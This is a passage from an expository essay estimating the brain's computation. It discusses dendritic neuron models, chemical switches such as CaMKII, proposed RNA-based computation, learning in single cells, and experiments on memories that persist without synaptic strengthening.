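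The table also supports the tree argument. Every model in it processes all its inputs at every step, including the integrate-and-fire neuron, which therefore needs far more computation here than the 5,000 FLOP/s quoted earlier. Counted this way, the smallest Branch-ELM needs about four times as many parameters as a point neuron with the same inputs, well within the twelvefold limit. The Branch-ELM relies on the shape of the real tree, since its performance fell when Spieler and colleagues scrambled the assignment of synapses to branches.

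The integrate-and-fire neuron's score of 0.912 and the number of memory units in the fit both show that the dendrites still matter. The fit needed between 10 and 20 units, more than simple neuron models have, although time constants of around 25 milliseconds were long enough. This gives a direct estimate of the hidden electrical state that such a cell carries between spikes, perhaps fifteen numbers, most of which fade within a tenth of a second.

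*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) supports the same conclusion for another cell type. It combined a one-compartment biophysical soma with a small neural network that supplies the current arriving from the dendrites. The hybrid reproduced the somatic voltage of a detailed CA1 cell model and ran up to ten times faster. Adjusting only the soma's parameters gave a worse fit, so the dendrites did contribute, but a small network could capture their effect.

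Human neurons may take more computation to simulate than rat neurons. Shapira and colleagues report that deep networks of every size tested predicted a human layer 2/3 cell less accurately than its rat counterpart. However, they measured complexity by network depth, and the ELM results show that depth can greatly overstate complexity. A human cell that needs a deeper convolutional network than a rat cell might need only a few more memory units in an ELM.

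All of these networks imitate a simulation, so they leave out whatever it leaves out. The simulated cell had 1,278 inputs, where a real one may have 10,000, and its input was random, without the structure that experience gives to signals in a living brain. Beniaguev and colleagues also required millisecond timing. If downstream cells respond only to average firing rates, as Carlsmith suspects they often do, a model that needs less computation would be enough. Including the largest omission would take more computation. The simulation fixed every synaptic weight and channel, whereas a living cell continually adjusts both through the chemistry beneath its membrane.

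## Chemical computation inside the cell

The reactions that adjust a neuron's synapses and channels can also combine signals, hold a state after a signal has ended and respond to the order in which inputs arrive. Most of this depends on proteins that switch between two forms.

### Proteins as switches

Enzymes called kinases attach a phosphate group to other proteins (phosphorylation), and enzymes called phosphatases remove it. The phosphate's electric charge changes the protein's shape, which can turn an enzyme on, close a channel or let two proteins bind.

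Let x be the fraction of a protein's copies that carry the phosphate. If the kinase converts bare copies at rate k and the phosphatase converts them back at rate p,

dx/dt = k(1 − x) − px

and x settles at k/(k + p). When a signal makes the kinase nine times as fast as the phosphatase, 90% of the copies carry the phosphate. When the signal ends, k drops and x follows within a time of about 1/p. The protein measures how strong the signal is now, and soon loses the record.

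Synapses contain a great deal of this machinery. The Sanger Institute's *Switches, circuits, brain and disease* (2009) reports evidence that neurotransmitters control molecular circuits inside synapses, each of which contains hundreds of interacting proteins. Bray's 1995 paper compared such circuits to neural networks. Each protein's activity depends on that of several others, but evolution has set the strengths of these influences, whereas a neural network learns them. Proteins also drift through the cell and act on any matching partner they meet, with no wires connecting them. Ramakrishnan and Bhalla, a computer scientist and a computational neuroscientist, argued in 2009 that protein-based computers are so unlike silicon ones that understanding them will probably require different intellectual tools.

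### A loop that keeps its state

A protein switch can keep its state if it feeds back on itself. In 1985 the neuroscientist John Lisman described a kinase that, once it carries a phosphate, phosphorylates other copies of itself. Phosphorylated copies meet bare ones at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), so

dx/dt = a·x(1 − x) − v·x/(K + x)

Here a is the rate of self-phosphorylation. The subtracted term describes a phosphatase, which works at close to its top rate, v, once x is well above K.

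With a = 1 per minute, v = 0.18 per minute and K = 0.1, values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, dx/dt is zero when x is 0, 0.1 or 0.8. At x = 0.05, the kinase adds 0.0475 per minute and the phosphatase removes 0.06, so x falls to 0. At x = 0.2, the kinase adds 0.16 and the phosphatase removes 0.12, so x climbs until the rates balance at 0.8. The switch stores one bit because it has two stable states, 0 and 0.8, with a tipping point between them at 0.1.

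Calcium can set the switch if it is present for long enough. Suppose calcium, while present, adds phosphates at an extra rate of 0.05(1 − x) per minute. One minute of calcium brings x to about 0.04, and x then falls back to 0. Three minutes brings x to about 0.12, past the tipping point, and x then rises to 0.8 and stays there.

Lisman wanted to explain how a memory could outlast the molecules that store it. Suppose the cell destroys copies of the kinase, with a half-life of three days, and replaces them with unphosphorylated ones. This subtracts a further 0.00016x per minute. The remaining active copies phosphorylate the new ones within a minute or two, so the upper state moves only from 0.8 to 0.7998. With these rates, the upper state would disappear only if the average copy lasted less than about four minutes.

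The best-known candidate for such a switch is CaMKII, an enzyme that is abundant at excitatory synapses. Its copies form assemblies of twelve. Calcium activates them through a helper protein, and an active copy can phosphorylate its neighbour, which then stays partly active after the calcium has gone. Experiments have established all of this, but not that CaMKII stays on for as long as a memory lasts. In 2009 Ryohei Yasuda's group measured CaMKII activity in single dendritic spines, the small bulges that receive most excitatory synapses. After a stimulus that enlarged the spine, the activity faded within minutes, but the enlargement lasted much longer. CaMKII may therefore start a lasting change that something else maintains.

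The small size of synapses is another difficulty. In a spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres, a concentration of one micromolar is only about 60 molecules, so chance can flip a chemical switch that looks stable in an equation. Bhalla and Iyengar (1999), in *Emergent Properties of Networks of Biological Signaling Pathways*, simulated linked signalling pathways using measured reaction rates. They found feedback loops with two stable levels of activity, and a stimulus had to be strong and long enough to move a loop from one level to the other. They suggested that cells might store learned behaviour in such reactions. Bhalla, in *Signaling in small subcellular II*, later simulated an updated version of the circuit in volumes as small as a synapse and found that chemical noise overwhelmed the two-state behaviour.

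A 2005 simulation of CaMKII by Miller, Zhabotinsky, Lisman and Wang was more favourable. The lifetime of a state grew exponentially with the number of CaMKII assemblies. About fifteen assemblies could hold a state for a few years to a human lifetime, even though the cell replaced each protein about every 30 hours. A small chemical switch can therefore be stable enough to store a memory, but its stability depends on the details of the circuit.

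Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, note that such switches also need a continuous supply of energy. If metabolism stops, the phosphatases and chemical decay can erase the state, whereas a DNA sequence can remain readable long after the cell has died.

### Cascades that amplify, sharpen and filter

Signals often pass through several kinases in a row. In the MAPK cascade, which carries signals from the membrane towards the nucleus, each of three kinases activates the next. If every active molecule activates ten others, one active molecule leads to a thousand after three steps.

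A cascade can also make a gradual signal more decisive. Biochemists often describe the response y to an input u by

y = uⁿ/(Kⁿ + uⁿ)

When the Hill coefficient, n, is 1, the input must rise 81-fold to take the response from 10% to 90% of its maximum, but when n is 5, a 2.4-fold rise is enough. In 1996 Huang and Ferrell found that the MAPK cascade in extracts of frog eggs behaves roughly as if n were 5, so a cell can use it to make something close to a yes-or-no decision.

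Slow reactions filter out brief signals. Suppose a protein's activity responds to its input with a time constant of one minute. A one-second input raises the activity to less than 2% of the level that a constant input would produce, and a two-minute input raises it to 86%. A neuron could use this to respond only to sustained activity rather than to isolated spikes.

Chemistry can also distinguish the order of inputs. *Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales mediated by reaction-diffusion chemistry* (Bhalla, 2017) simulated five synapses along a short stretch of dendrite. Each active synapse produced a chemical signal that spread along the dendrite and strengthened the reaction at its neighbour. When the synapses fired in order and at the right speed, the reaction built up as it travelled. The same five inputs in a scrambled order produced a weaker reaction.

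Five synapses can fire in 120 orders. Bhalla's abstract models clearly distinguished the correct order from the others, while more realistic simulations with noisy input did so less clearly. He expected an ordered sequence to commonly produce about twice the response of a scrambled one. The sequences lasted between 1.5 and 4 seconds, much longer than a membrane's voltage takes to fade. Experimenters have seen electrical discrimination of sequences lasting about 40 milliseconds, but the slower chemical discrimination was a prediction. Experiments on brain slices had shown calcium building up along 20-micrometre stretches of dendrite, one possible requirement of the mechanism.

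### Combining signals and controlling genes

A protein with several phosphorylation sites can combine signals from different sources. *Interfacing Neural Network Components and Nucleic Acids* (Lissek, 2017) describes DARPP-32, a protein in certain neurons of the striatum, a region involved in movement and reward. When dopamine acts on D1 receptors, DARPP-32 gains a phosphate at position 34 and loses one at position 75. Calcium entering through NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate, causes it to lose both, while another type of glutamate receptor causes it to gain the one at 75. With the phosphate at position 34, DARPP-32 blocks a major phosphatase, and this affects which genes the cell uses. The protein's state therefore depends on the combination of dopamine and glutamate signals. Researchers have observed these phosphorylation changes directly.

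The control regions of genes combine signals too. Suppose a cell copies a gene only when transcription factors A and B are both attached near it, and they attach independently with probabilities p_A and p_B. The rate of copying is then

β·p_A·p_B

where β is the maximum rate. If both probabilities are 0.9, the gene runs at 81% of its maximum. If one falls to 0.1, the gene runs at 9%. This is a soft version of a logical AND. If either factor were enough, the rate would be β[1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)], a soft OR, and one attached factor could keep the gene near its maximum.

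In real neurons, the response to calcium can depend on how it entered the cell. Lissek reports that calcium from NMDA receptors acts mainly through a DNA control region called the serum response element, while calcium from voltage-sensitive channels also acts through a second region, the cAMP response element. Activity at only the first region therefore suggests that the calcium came from NMDA receptors, and activity at both regions suggests that it came from voltage-sensitive channels. Different parts of a control region for the gene *c-fos* likewise respond to different signals, such as glutamate and a growth factor.

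### Counting chemical computations

Bhalla (2014), in *Molecular computation in neurons*, argues that neurons do far more computing than adding up electrical signals and passing them on. For example, a neuron has to decide chemically whether a pattern of input deserves a lasting change. Carlsmith cites the paper for an estimate of a million chemical "computations per second" per neuron, but does not reproduce a derivation. One combination that gives a million is

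10,000 synapses × 100 reactions per synapse × 1 step per second = 10⁶ steps per second.

This is consistent with the hundreds of proteins in a synapse and with Bhalla's timescale of seconds for much synaptic chemistry. But if each phosphate transfer counted as a computation, a neuron's many millions of molecules could easily give a higher total.

Bhalla's 2017 paper counts a larger unit, the discrimination of one sequence of inputs. A pyramidal cell has about 10,000 micrometres of dendrite, and each sequence needs about 10 micrometres:

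10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000 separate blocks

1,000 × 5 = 5,000 blocks, if they may overlap

5,000 ÷ 10 seconds per sequence = 500 discriminations per second.

Waves of calcium released from stores inside the cell are faster and might raise the total to 5,000 discriminations. That is 200 times fewer than a million chemical steps, but the figures do not conflict, because one discrimination takes many reactions. The synapse counts and firing rates given earlier imply that a neuron receives about 100 to 10,000 spikes per second. A million chemical steps would greatly exceed that range, but 500 discriminations would fall within it.

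Bhalla also made a more speculative estimate of how many different sequences a neuron could recognise. If each of the five positions in a block can use any of seven nearby synapses, the block accepts 7⁵, or about 17,000, combinations, and 5,000 blocks accept about 85 million. This is the number of inputs that could produce a response, and the cell does not perform 85 million operations to respond to one of them. The same caution applies to the count in *ATP consumption in molecular signaling of CA1 Hippocampus neurons*, where Rasumov and De Schutter (2015) started from 2,000 signalling reactions and found more than 60 million possible feedback loops. That count measures how densely the reactions connect, but gives little indication of how often the cell uses the loops.

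Researchers have no agreed unit of computation that would settle the matter. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, Larson, a co-founder of a project to simulate a small worm, regards even what it means to "process information" as an unsolved problem in neuroscience. He thinks gene expression may be a slow but complex form of computation, with memory held in combinations of proteins.

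Speed limits which tasks each process could contribute to. Viswan and Bhalla (2023), in *Understanding molecular signaling cascades in neural disease using multi-resolution models*, put the range of signalling events at milliseconds to potentially a lifetime. For the handling of RNA and protein, Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, collected measured rates, from which some of these times follow:

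| Process | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Detecting the relative timing of spikes for synaptic plasticity | A few milliseconds |
| Chemical recognition of an input sequence (modelled) | 0.2 to 10 seconds |
| Signalling cascades in synapses | Seconds or longer |
| Cutting one unwanted stretch out of an RNA molecule | 30 seconds |
| Building a protein of 500 amino acids | 45 to 100 seconds |
| Copying a gene of 10,000 bases into RNA | 2 to 9 minutes |
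| Loss of half the copies of a typical RNA | 7 hours |

A neuron takes longer to make a new protein than a person takes to catch a ball, so gene expression can affect the catch only through changes the neuron made earlier. Carlsmith therefore suggests that an estimate for a brief task can leave out the slower mechanisms, but an estimate for learning has to include them. He adds that a slow change can depend on frequent updates. For example, a synapse might change its strength only once an hour but have to track calcium from millisecond to millisecond, because the calcium levels determine when the change occurs.

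### RNA as a general-purpose computer

Akhlaghpour proposes that cells use RNA for universal computation, which would be much more powerful than switches and cascades. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. The standard example is Alan Turing's imaginary machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Akhlaghpour argues that a chemical or neural network with a fixed number of variables is not known to be universal in any physically realistic form, because a computation may need more memory than the network has. An RNA molecule is a string of symbols that can grow to provide more memory.

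He builds his computer from combinatory logic, a system from the 1920s in which a program is a string of symbols and running it means rewriting the string. Three of the rules are

Kxy = x

Cxyz = xzy

Bxyz = x(yz)

K deletes a term, C swaps two terms and B groups two terms inside brackets. For example, the rule for C turns CKxy into Kyx, and the rule for K then turns Kyx into y, so CK selects the second of two items. With a rule that copies terms, or a way for programs to refer to themselves, such steps can compute anything a Turing machine can.

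In the RNA version, short sequences stand for the letters. One enzyme recognises the sequence for C and swaps the next two pieces of the strand, while another recognises K and cuts a piece out. Brackets are harder because an enzyme would have to find the closing bracket that matches each opening one. Akhlaghpour represents each pair by complementary sequences, which stick together and fold the strand into a loop. This brings the matching brackets side by side, so the enzyme can treat the whole loop as one term. When a program refers to itself, the cell's ordinary copying of DNA into RNA supplies a fresh copy of the program.

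The mathematics shows that such a system would be universal if it existed. Cells do cut, join and reorder RNA, and their RNA folds into nested loops. But when Akhlaghpour wrote, nobody had found enzymes that treat particular sequences as instructions of this kind. He presented the models as a proof of principle.

He also lists several difficulties. An estimated 20% to 50% of messenger RNAs can fold in more than one way, which would put the brackets in the wrong places. RNA is also short-lived, so a lasting memory would have to be written back into DNA, and the evidence that mature neurons do this is disputed. Fitch's objection that no known mechanism converts synaptic patterns into base sequences applies here too.

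Speed is a further problem. Akhlaghpour's program for adding two numbers takes about 10,000 cuts and joins. The cell's splicing machinery needs about 30 seconds for two cuts and one join, or 10 seconds per operation. One after another, the operations would take

10,000 × 10 seconds = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Working on many parts of the strand at once would reduce the time needed, and better programs or faster enzymes might exist. Cells copy RNA at 36 to 200 bits per second, which is fast enough to record the information in speech as someone talks. But thinking about what the person said would take many edits per symbol, so fast copying does not solve the speed problem.

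Universality is also a weaker reason to look for an RNA computer than it may seem. No physical computer, including a laptop, has unlimited memory, so none is universal in the strict sense. A brain with a fixed but enormous number of synapses could likewise handle every task a person ever faces without being universal. Evolution might have found the kind of computer the theory describes, but human abilities do not require it.

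### Learning in single-celled organisms

Single-celled organisms have no synapses, so they offer a more direct test of what chemistry inside a cell can do. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism, contracts into a ball when jolted. If the jolts continue and do no harm, it contracts less often, a simple form of learning called habituation. It still contracts when the jolt is stronger, so it is not merely exhausted. In 2023 Wallace Marshall's group used an automated device to deliver identical jolts and followed individual cells. Each cell changed in a single step from usually contracting to usually ignoring the jolts. The smooth decline seen in groups came from cells switching at different times. The single-step change looks like a two-state chemical switch, though the behavioural measurements did not identify the molecules.

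*Stentor* also varies its response to continued irritation. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described cells that bent away, changed the beating of their cilia, contracted, and finally detached and left. A later attempt to repeat this failed, but Gershman and colleagues point out that it used a different species. A 2019 experiment with the correct species confirmed the behaviour. To choose a new response after others have failed, the cell needs some record of recent events, though that record need not last beyond the encounter.

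Pavlovian conditioning is more demanding, because the cell has to connect a neutral stimulus with something that matters to it. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber tried to train *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. In each trial she dipped a wire into the culture for 15 seconds, and on every third trial she coated it with bacteria. After training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before. Untrained cells and cells exposed only to the clean wire did not show this change. In later experiments the response persisted for 3 hours after widely spaced training but not after closely spaced training, and Gelber eventually reported retention of up to 12 hours.

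Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that bacteria left in the water near the wire could have attracted the cells. Gelber replied that she stirred the culture between trials, and that Jensen's tests used far more bacteria than hers. Katz and Deterline then repeated the experiment and found the same effect, but it disappeared when they stirred vigorously after the last training trial. They concluded that the cells had been following leftover food.

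Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that stirring spreads bacteria through the culture, so the wire no longer predicts where food is and the animals stop responding to it. They also note that Katz and Deterline counted cells near the wire, whereas Gelber counted cells clinging to it. They conclude that Gelber's experiments convincingly demonstrated conditioning. That seems too strong, since leftover food explains the stirring result at least as well as learning does. Moving trained cells into clean fluid before the test would separate the two explanations better than reinterpreting the old results.

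A 1979 study gives some independent support for conditioning. *Paramecium* came to avoid a vibration that was paired with an unpleasant stimulus, and the effect disappeared when the two occurred at unrelated times, as it should if the cells were learning the connection. But earlier experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results, so the evidence for habituation in single cells is much firmer than the evidence for conditioning. Either would show that an organism can keep a record of experience without synapses.

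### Spaced learning in human cells

Animals usually remember more from several short training sessions than from one long session of the same total length. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, looked for a similar effect in two human cell lines, one derived from kidney and one from neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells. They gave the cells a gene for a light-producing protein, controlled by CREB, a transcription factor that neurons use to form long-term memories. They then applied pulses of chemicals that activate the kinases through which neurons respond to learning.

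Kukushkin reports in *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells* that one three-minute pulse turned the gene on for a couple of hours. Four such pulses, spaced 10 minutes apart, produced only a slightly stronger response at first, but it stayed almost unchanged for at least 24 hours. One continuous 12-minute pulse, equal in total length to the four spaced pulses, had a weaker effect. The spaced pulses also activated CREB and ERK (the last kinase in a MAPK cascade) more strongly, and blocking either one eliminated the difference.

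A simple mechanism could produce part of this effect. Suppose a kinase reaches full activity during a pulse and stays active for five minutes afterwards. One 12-minute pulse then gives 17 minutes of activity, while four three-minute pulses give 4 × (3 + 5) = 32 minutes. The cell does not need to count the pulses or store the interval between them. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) goes further, presenting minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitisation and the spacing effect.

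The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary signalling chemistry responds to the timing of inputs over minutes, but weaker evidence that kidney cells learn in the fuller sense. The measured "memory" was the output of an added gene, and the experiment did not show that a kidney cell used it to respond better to a later situation. Kukushkin does describe a different response to repetition in insulin-producing cells, which release twice as much insulin during a second 20-minute pulse of glucose as during the first. Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember* (2025) places his work within a small but enthusiastic field whose researchers regard such memories as adaptive.

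### Upkeep and cognition

Kidney cells and pond organisms have many of the same signalling molecules as neurons, which suggests that this machinery may serve cell upkeep rather than the brain's information processing. Every cell has to repair itself, regulate its energy use and respond to damage, and a neuron also has thousands of synapses to maintain. A laptop contains small processors that constantly compute how to manage its battery and fans, but counting their operations would not reveal how much computing a spreadsheet needs. Carlsmith raises this possibility for the molecules at synapses, some of which may only maintain a single synaptic weight, though that is itself a substantial job.

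Gershman and colleagues describe a related account as the best-established theory of gene regulation in memory. On this account, memories are stored in synapses, and chemical marks on DNA and its packaging proteins let the neuron make the proteins that synapses need to change. They point out that this cannot explain learning in an organism without synapses. The account could still be right about neurons, which may have kept the old chemistry for maintenance after synapses took over storage.

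Ciliates, the group that includes *Stentor* and *Paramecium*, have relatives of many molecules involved in animal memory, including calmodulin and several kinases. Gershman and colleagues therefore ask whether animals inherited a way of storing memories inside cells. But those molecules also control movement, growth and metabolism, so they may have survived for a billion years for reasons other than memory.

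The laptop comparison is also limited because a neuron's kinases alter its channels, and so alter which spikes it sends in response to later input. Kinases can therefore affect thought even if they evolved for upkeep. An estimate of brain computation depends on how much of their activity a simpler model can replace. If a thousand reactions only keep a synapse at its present strength, the model can replace them with one stored number. It has to store the order of inputs as well if the reactions also record that order over several seconds.

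## Experiments that look for memory inside neurons rather than at synapses

Chemical reactions inside a neuron can hold a record of past signals, but that does not show that animals store memories there. To test whether they do, researchers have trained single cells, erased the synaptic changes that follow learning, and injected molecules from trained animals into untrained ones.

These experiments challenge the well-supported synaptic account of memory. In *Aplysia*, a sea slug, repeated noxious stimulation makes the animal withdraw its gill more strongly for days, and the synapses between the sensory and motor neurons behind this reflex grow stronger. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* (Sossin, 2018) also describes experiments in which vertebrates no longer showed a memory after researchers used light to weaken the inputs to cells involved in it. Sossin adds that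 the success of deep learning, in which artificial networks learn by adjusting weights, has greatly increased confidence that networks of adjustable connections are a powerful way to learn.

*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* finds that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in memory storage, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. One difficulty is that weakening a synapse might block access to a memory without erasing it, just as unplugging a hard drive makes its files unavailable.

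### Gallistel's case for stored numbers

The theoretical case against synaptic storage begins with what animals remember. Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*, describes desert ants that search for food on journeys of more than an hour and 1,200 metres, then set a course for the nest. The ant keeps track of its position by adding up its steps:

x = Σ sᵢ sin θᵢ and y = Σ sᵢ cos θᵢ

Here sᵢ is the length of step i and θᵢ is its compass direction, so x and y are the distances east and north of the nest. The way home is (−x, −y). An ant that has found food also stores x and y so it can return to the same place.

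Gallistel's *The Coding Question* describes bees that find no nectar at a familiar site and fly directly to a second site they know about from watching other bees dance in the hive. To work out the course, they have to subtract one stored location from the other. Behavior like this is good evidence that nervous systems store quantities, but it doesn't show what form the stored quantities take.

The next premise is that a brain must be able to store a quantity when it learns it and retrieve it later for a purpose it could not have foreseen. A parent who agrees to collect the dry cleaning before picking up the children combines remembered distances, driving times and closing times within seconds. Gallistel argues that bare associations cannot support this. A brain that holds only a link between two names cannot infer whether they belong to former spouses, business partners or neighbouring towns.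 But synapses can store more than bare associations. For example, a network could contain cells that represent the relation "was married to" and connect them to the cells for both people.

The third premise is that a synaptic weight is a bad place to store a number because too many things affect it. Suppose that pairing a tone with a puff of air strengthens a synapse by 0.10 when the two are 0.2 seconds apart, and by 0.05 when they are 0.4 seconds apart. A gain of 0.10 could then come from one pairing at the shorter interval or two at the longer one, so a cell could not recover either the interval or the number of pairings from the weight. In the Nautilus article *Stop Saying the Brain Learns By Rewiring Itself* (2017), Gallistel recalls that when he asked about twenty leading neuroscientists at a workshop how synapses could store a number, several became angry or changed the subject.

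There is an answer, however, if the number is spread over several synapses. Suppose two input cells connect to one output cell. One cue produces the activity pattern (1, 1) in the inputs, and another produces (1, −1), where −1 means a drop below the cell's resting rate. To store the number 3 for the first cue and 7 for the second, a learning rule can multiply each number by its cue's pattern, add the results and halve them:

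w = ½ [3 × (1, 1) + 7 × (1, −1)] = (5, −2)

The first cue then makes the output 5 − 2 = 3, and the second makes it 5 + 2 = 7. Neither weight equals 3 or 7, and both weights contribute to both memories. The network can store each number in one step and retrieve it when its cue appears. Other cells could then add or subtract the retrieved numbers. Engineers have studied memories of this kind since the 1970s.

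Distributed storage has drawbacks. With two inputs, the network can keep only two unrelated numbers apart, and similar cues interfere with each other. If the first weight drifts from 5 to 5.5, both answers change by 0.5. The network also needs a cue that resembles the original experience, whereas Gallistel has in mind something closer to computer memory, where an address doesn't depend on what is stored there. Still, the network in the example can store numbers, even though a single weight stores them badly. The third premise therefore better supports the claim that synaptic storage is inefficient and imprecise than the claim that it is impossible.

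The last premise is that molecules would store memories well. DNA and RNA are polynucleotides, chains in which each position holds one of four bases and so carries 2 bits. Ten positions allow about a million (4¹⁰) sequences, enough to record any duration up to 17 minutes to the nearest millisecond. Keeping the sequence takes little energy. Cells already have machinery to read it, but nobody has found machinery that writes an experienced duration into a neuron's DNA or RNA sequence. The argument gives researchers a reason to look inside the cell, but brains may have evolved a less efficient form of memory, so only experiments can show what they use.

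### Training a Purkinje cell through its own inputs

The blink reflex provides the most direct test. The standard account of Purkinje cell timing needs different granule cells to be active at different moments. In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues at Lund University removed this variation by bypassing the granule cells and stimulating their axons, the parallel fibres, with a regular train of electrical pulses. After a fixed delay they stimulated the climbing fibre, and they repeated the pairing every 15 seconds.

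*A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism* (Johansson, 2015) reports results for 23 cells that, after training, paused their firing in response to a train of pulses. The timing of the pauses matched the training intervals of 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Before training, the same pulses had either increased the cells' firing or left it unchanged. In 15 cells, the pulses continued for 150 to 600 milliseconds beyond the interval, but the cells still resumed firing at about the learned time. The pause was also similar whether the train lasted 17.5 or 800 milliseconds. One cell learned an interval of 200 milliseconds and produced two pauses after it was retrained at 350.

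A change in synaptic weight cannot easily explain these results. Every stimulated fibre carried the same regular pulses, so no group of synapses was active only at the end of the interval. If training had weakened the synapses, an 800-millisecond train of pulses should have excited the cell less for all 800 milliseconds.

The researchers then used drugs to find out what produces the pause. Blocking the nearby inhibitory cells did not remove it. In cells trained with forelimb stimulation, the pause also survived blocking of the AMPA receptors, through which the parallel fibres normally excite the Purkinje cell. Blocking the receptor mGluR7 reduced the pause in all ten cells tested. This receptor starts a chemical cascade that probably opens potassium channels, silencing the cell. Johansson suggests that the cell learns an interval by selecting proteins that set the speed of the cascade. Gershman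 and colleagues point to another possible mechanism, an adjustable biochemical timer that depends on the enzyme CaMKII.

The stimulation might instead have sent spikes backwards along the parallel fibres to the granule cells, which then generated a varying pattern of input after all. Johansson replies that the recordings lacked the extra spikes this would cause, and that up to 81 further pulses would have disrupted any such pattern. This explanation also requires very short and very long trains of pulses to set off the same sequence in the granule cells. These are good reasons to reject it.

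It is less clear how much of the animal's memory depends on this mechanism. Freeman (2015), in *Cerebellar learning mechanisms*, attributes blink learning to weakened parallel-fibre synapses and strengthened synapses in a nucleus beneath the cerebellar cortex. *Absence of Parallel Fibre to Purkinje Cell LTD During Eyeblink Conditioning* tested for the weakening in twelve ferrets, using the direct-stimulation method, and found none. Synaptic changes in the nucleus could still contribute to the blink.

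Gallistel and colleagues examined the recordings one trial at a time and found that the pause was a single, unusually long gap between spikes. Its start and end times were almost uncorrelated across trials, so a pause that began early was no more likely to end early. If both times depended on one internal clock that ran fast on some trials and slow on others, they would shift together. The cell may therefore read its stored interval twice, once to begin the pause and once to end it.

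In 2015, Halverson, Khilkevich and Mauk recorded timed pauses in the Purkinje cells of rabbits during blink training, and ten Brinke and colleagues did the same in mice. But the experiments that trained the cell by directly stimulating its parallel fibres come from the Lund group. Independent replication of these would be valuable, since the preparation is fragile and requires several electrodes in a tiny volume of tissue. There is strong evidence that this type of cell can learn an interval without a time-varying input, but weaker evidence about which molecules store it.

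### Fear memories without stronger synapses

In 2015 Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT tested whether a memory could survive the loss of the synaptic strengthening that normally follows learning. The researchers used mice whose neurons made a marker protein if they were active during training. In some experiments the marker was a channel that opens in response to light, so the researchers could later make those same cells fire.

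The mice received foot shocks in a box. Immediately afterwards, some received anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis, and others received salt water. A day later, the marked cells of the mice given salt water had stronger synapses and more dendritic spines than their unmarked neighbours. In the drugged mice, marked and unmarked cells did not differ on either measure, and these mice froze much less than the others when they returned to the box.

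The next day, the researchers put the mice in a different box and shone light on the marked cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Both groups froze equally. A day later, the drugged mice again showed amnesia in the original box. Light did not cause freezing in mice that had explored the first box without receiving shocks. The researchers saw the same recovery when they replaced the first drug with another that blocks protein synthesis, and when they stimulated marked cells in two other brain regions.

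Forcing the cells to fire might have produced fear without recalling a specific memory, so the group also tested the memory's content. They marked the cells that responded to a harmless box and gave the mice anisomycin. Later they shocked the mice in a second box while stimulating the marked cells. The mice then froze in the first box, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third box. The marked cells evidently still represented the first box.

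These results show that the memory could persist without the extra strength of the inputs, but they don't establish that molecules in the cell body held it. The MIT group proposed that the memory was stored in which cells were connected to which. Marked cells in the dentate gyrus connected preferentially to marked cells in the next region, CA3, and the drug did not change this. If so, stronger inputs might mainly let ordinary cues trigger recall.

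Sossin objects that preferential connections are probably the result of synaptic changes, and he thinks some synaptic changes are more sensitive to the drug than others. He adds that the drug cannot have stopped all protein synthesis, because the cells still made the light-sensitive channel. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* groups the MIT experiment with those on Purkinje cells and *Aplysia* as challenges to the view that changes in synaptic strength fully explain memory. The MIT experiment challenges that view, but it fits a synaptic account in which the pattern of connections matters more than their strength. A good enough map of the connections might even capture such a memory.

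A later paper from the same laboratory, *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2018), again describes full recall when light activates the marked cells. Other researchers have recovered memories after different kinds of amnesia. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* cites work by Guskjolen and colleagues that used light to recover forgotten infant memories in adult mice. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports the same effect in mice trained at 17 days old and tested at 63 days. There is good evidence, then, that a seemingly lost memory can return when its cells fire, though the infant studies did not repeat the original drug experiment.

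Synaptic strength still matters for ordinary recall. *Optogenetics* describes mice with early Alzheimer's-like amnesia, in which light could also retrieve a lost memory. Strengthening the inputs to the marked cells restored the cells' dendritic spines and the animals' long-term memory.

### A memory that returns in *Aplysia*

In *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014) began with pairs of *Aplysia* neurons in a dish, one sensory and one motor. Five spaced pulses of serotonin, the neurotransmitter that noxious stimulation releases in the animal, made the sensory cell grow new contacts. The researchers counted the sensory cell's contacts before the pulses and 24 and 48 hours after them.

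After the second count, some cultures received one more pulse of serotonin as a reminder, followed by anisomycin. Earlier experiments had shown that a reminder makes a memory vulnerable to this drug. The table gives the average number of contacts as a percentage of the number before training.

| Treatment | At 24 hours | At 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 110% | 109% |
| Training | 193% | 198% |
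| Training, then anisomycin without a reminder | 181% | 192% |
| Training, then a reminder and anisomycin | 180% | 124% |

The reminder and the drug together brought the number of contacts back to about the untrained level. The cells lost 68% of the contacts they had grown during training, but they also lost 56% of the original ones and grew others. Even without disruption, trained cultures lost 48% of the contacts grown during training and 32% of the original ones over the same day, while fresh growth kept the total steady.

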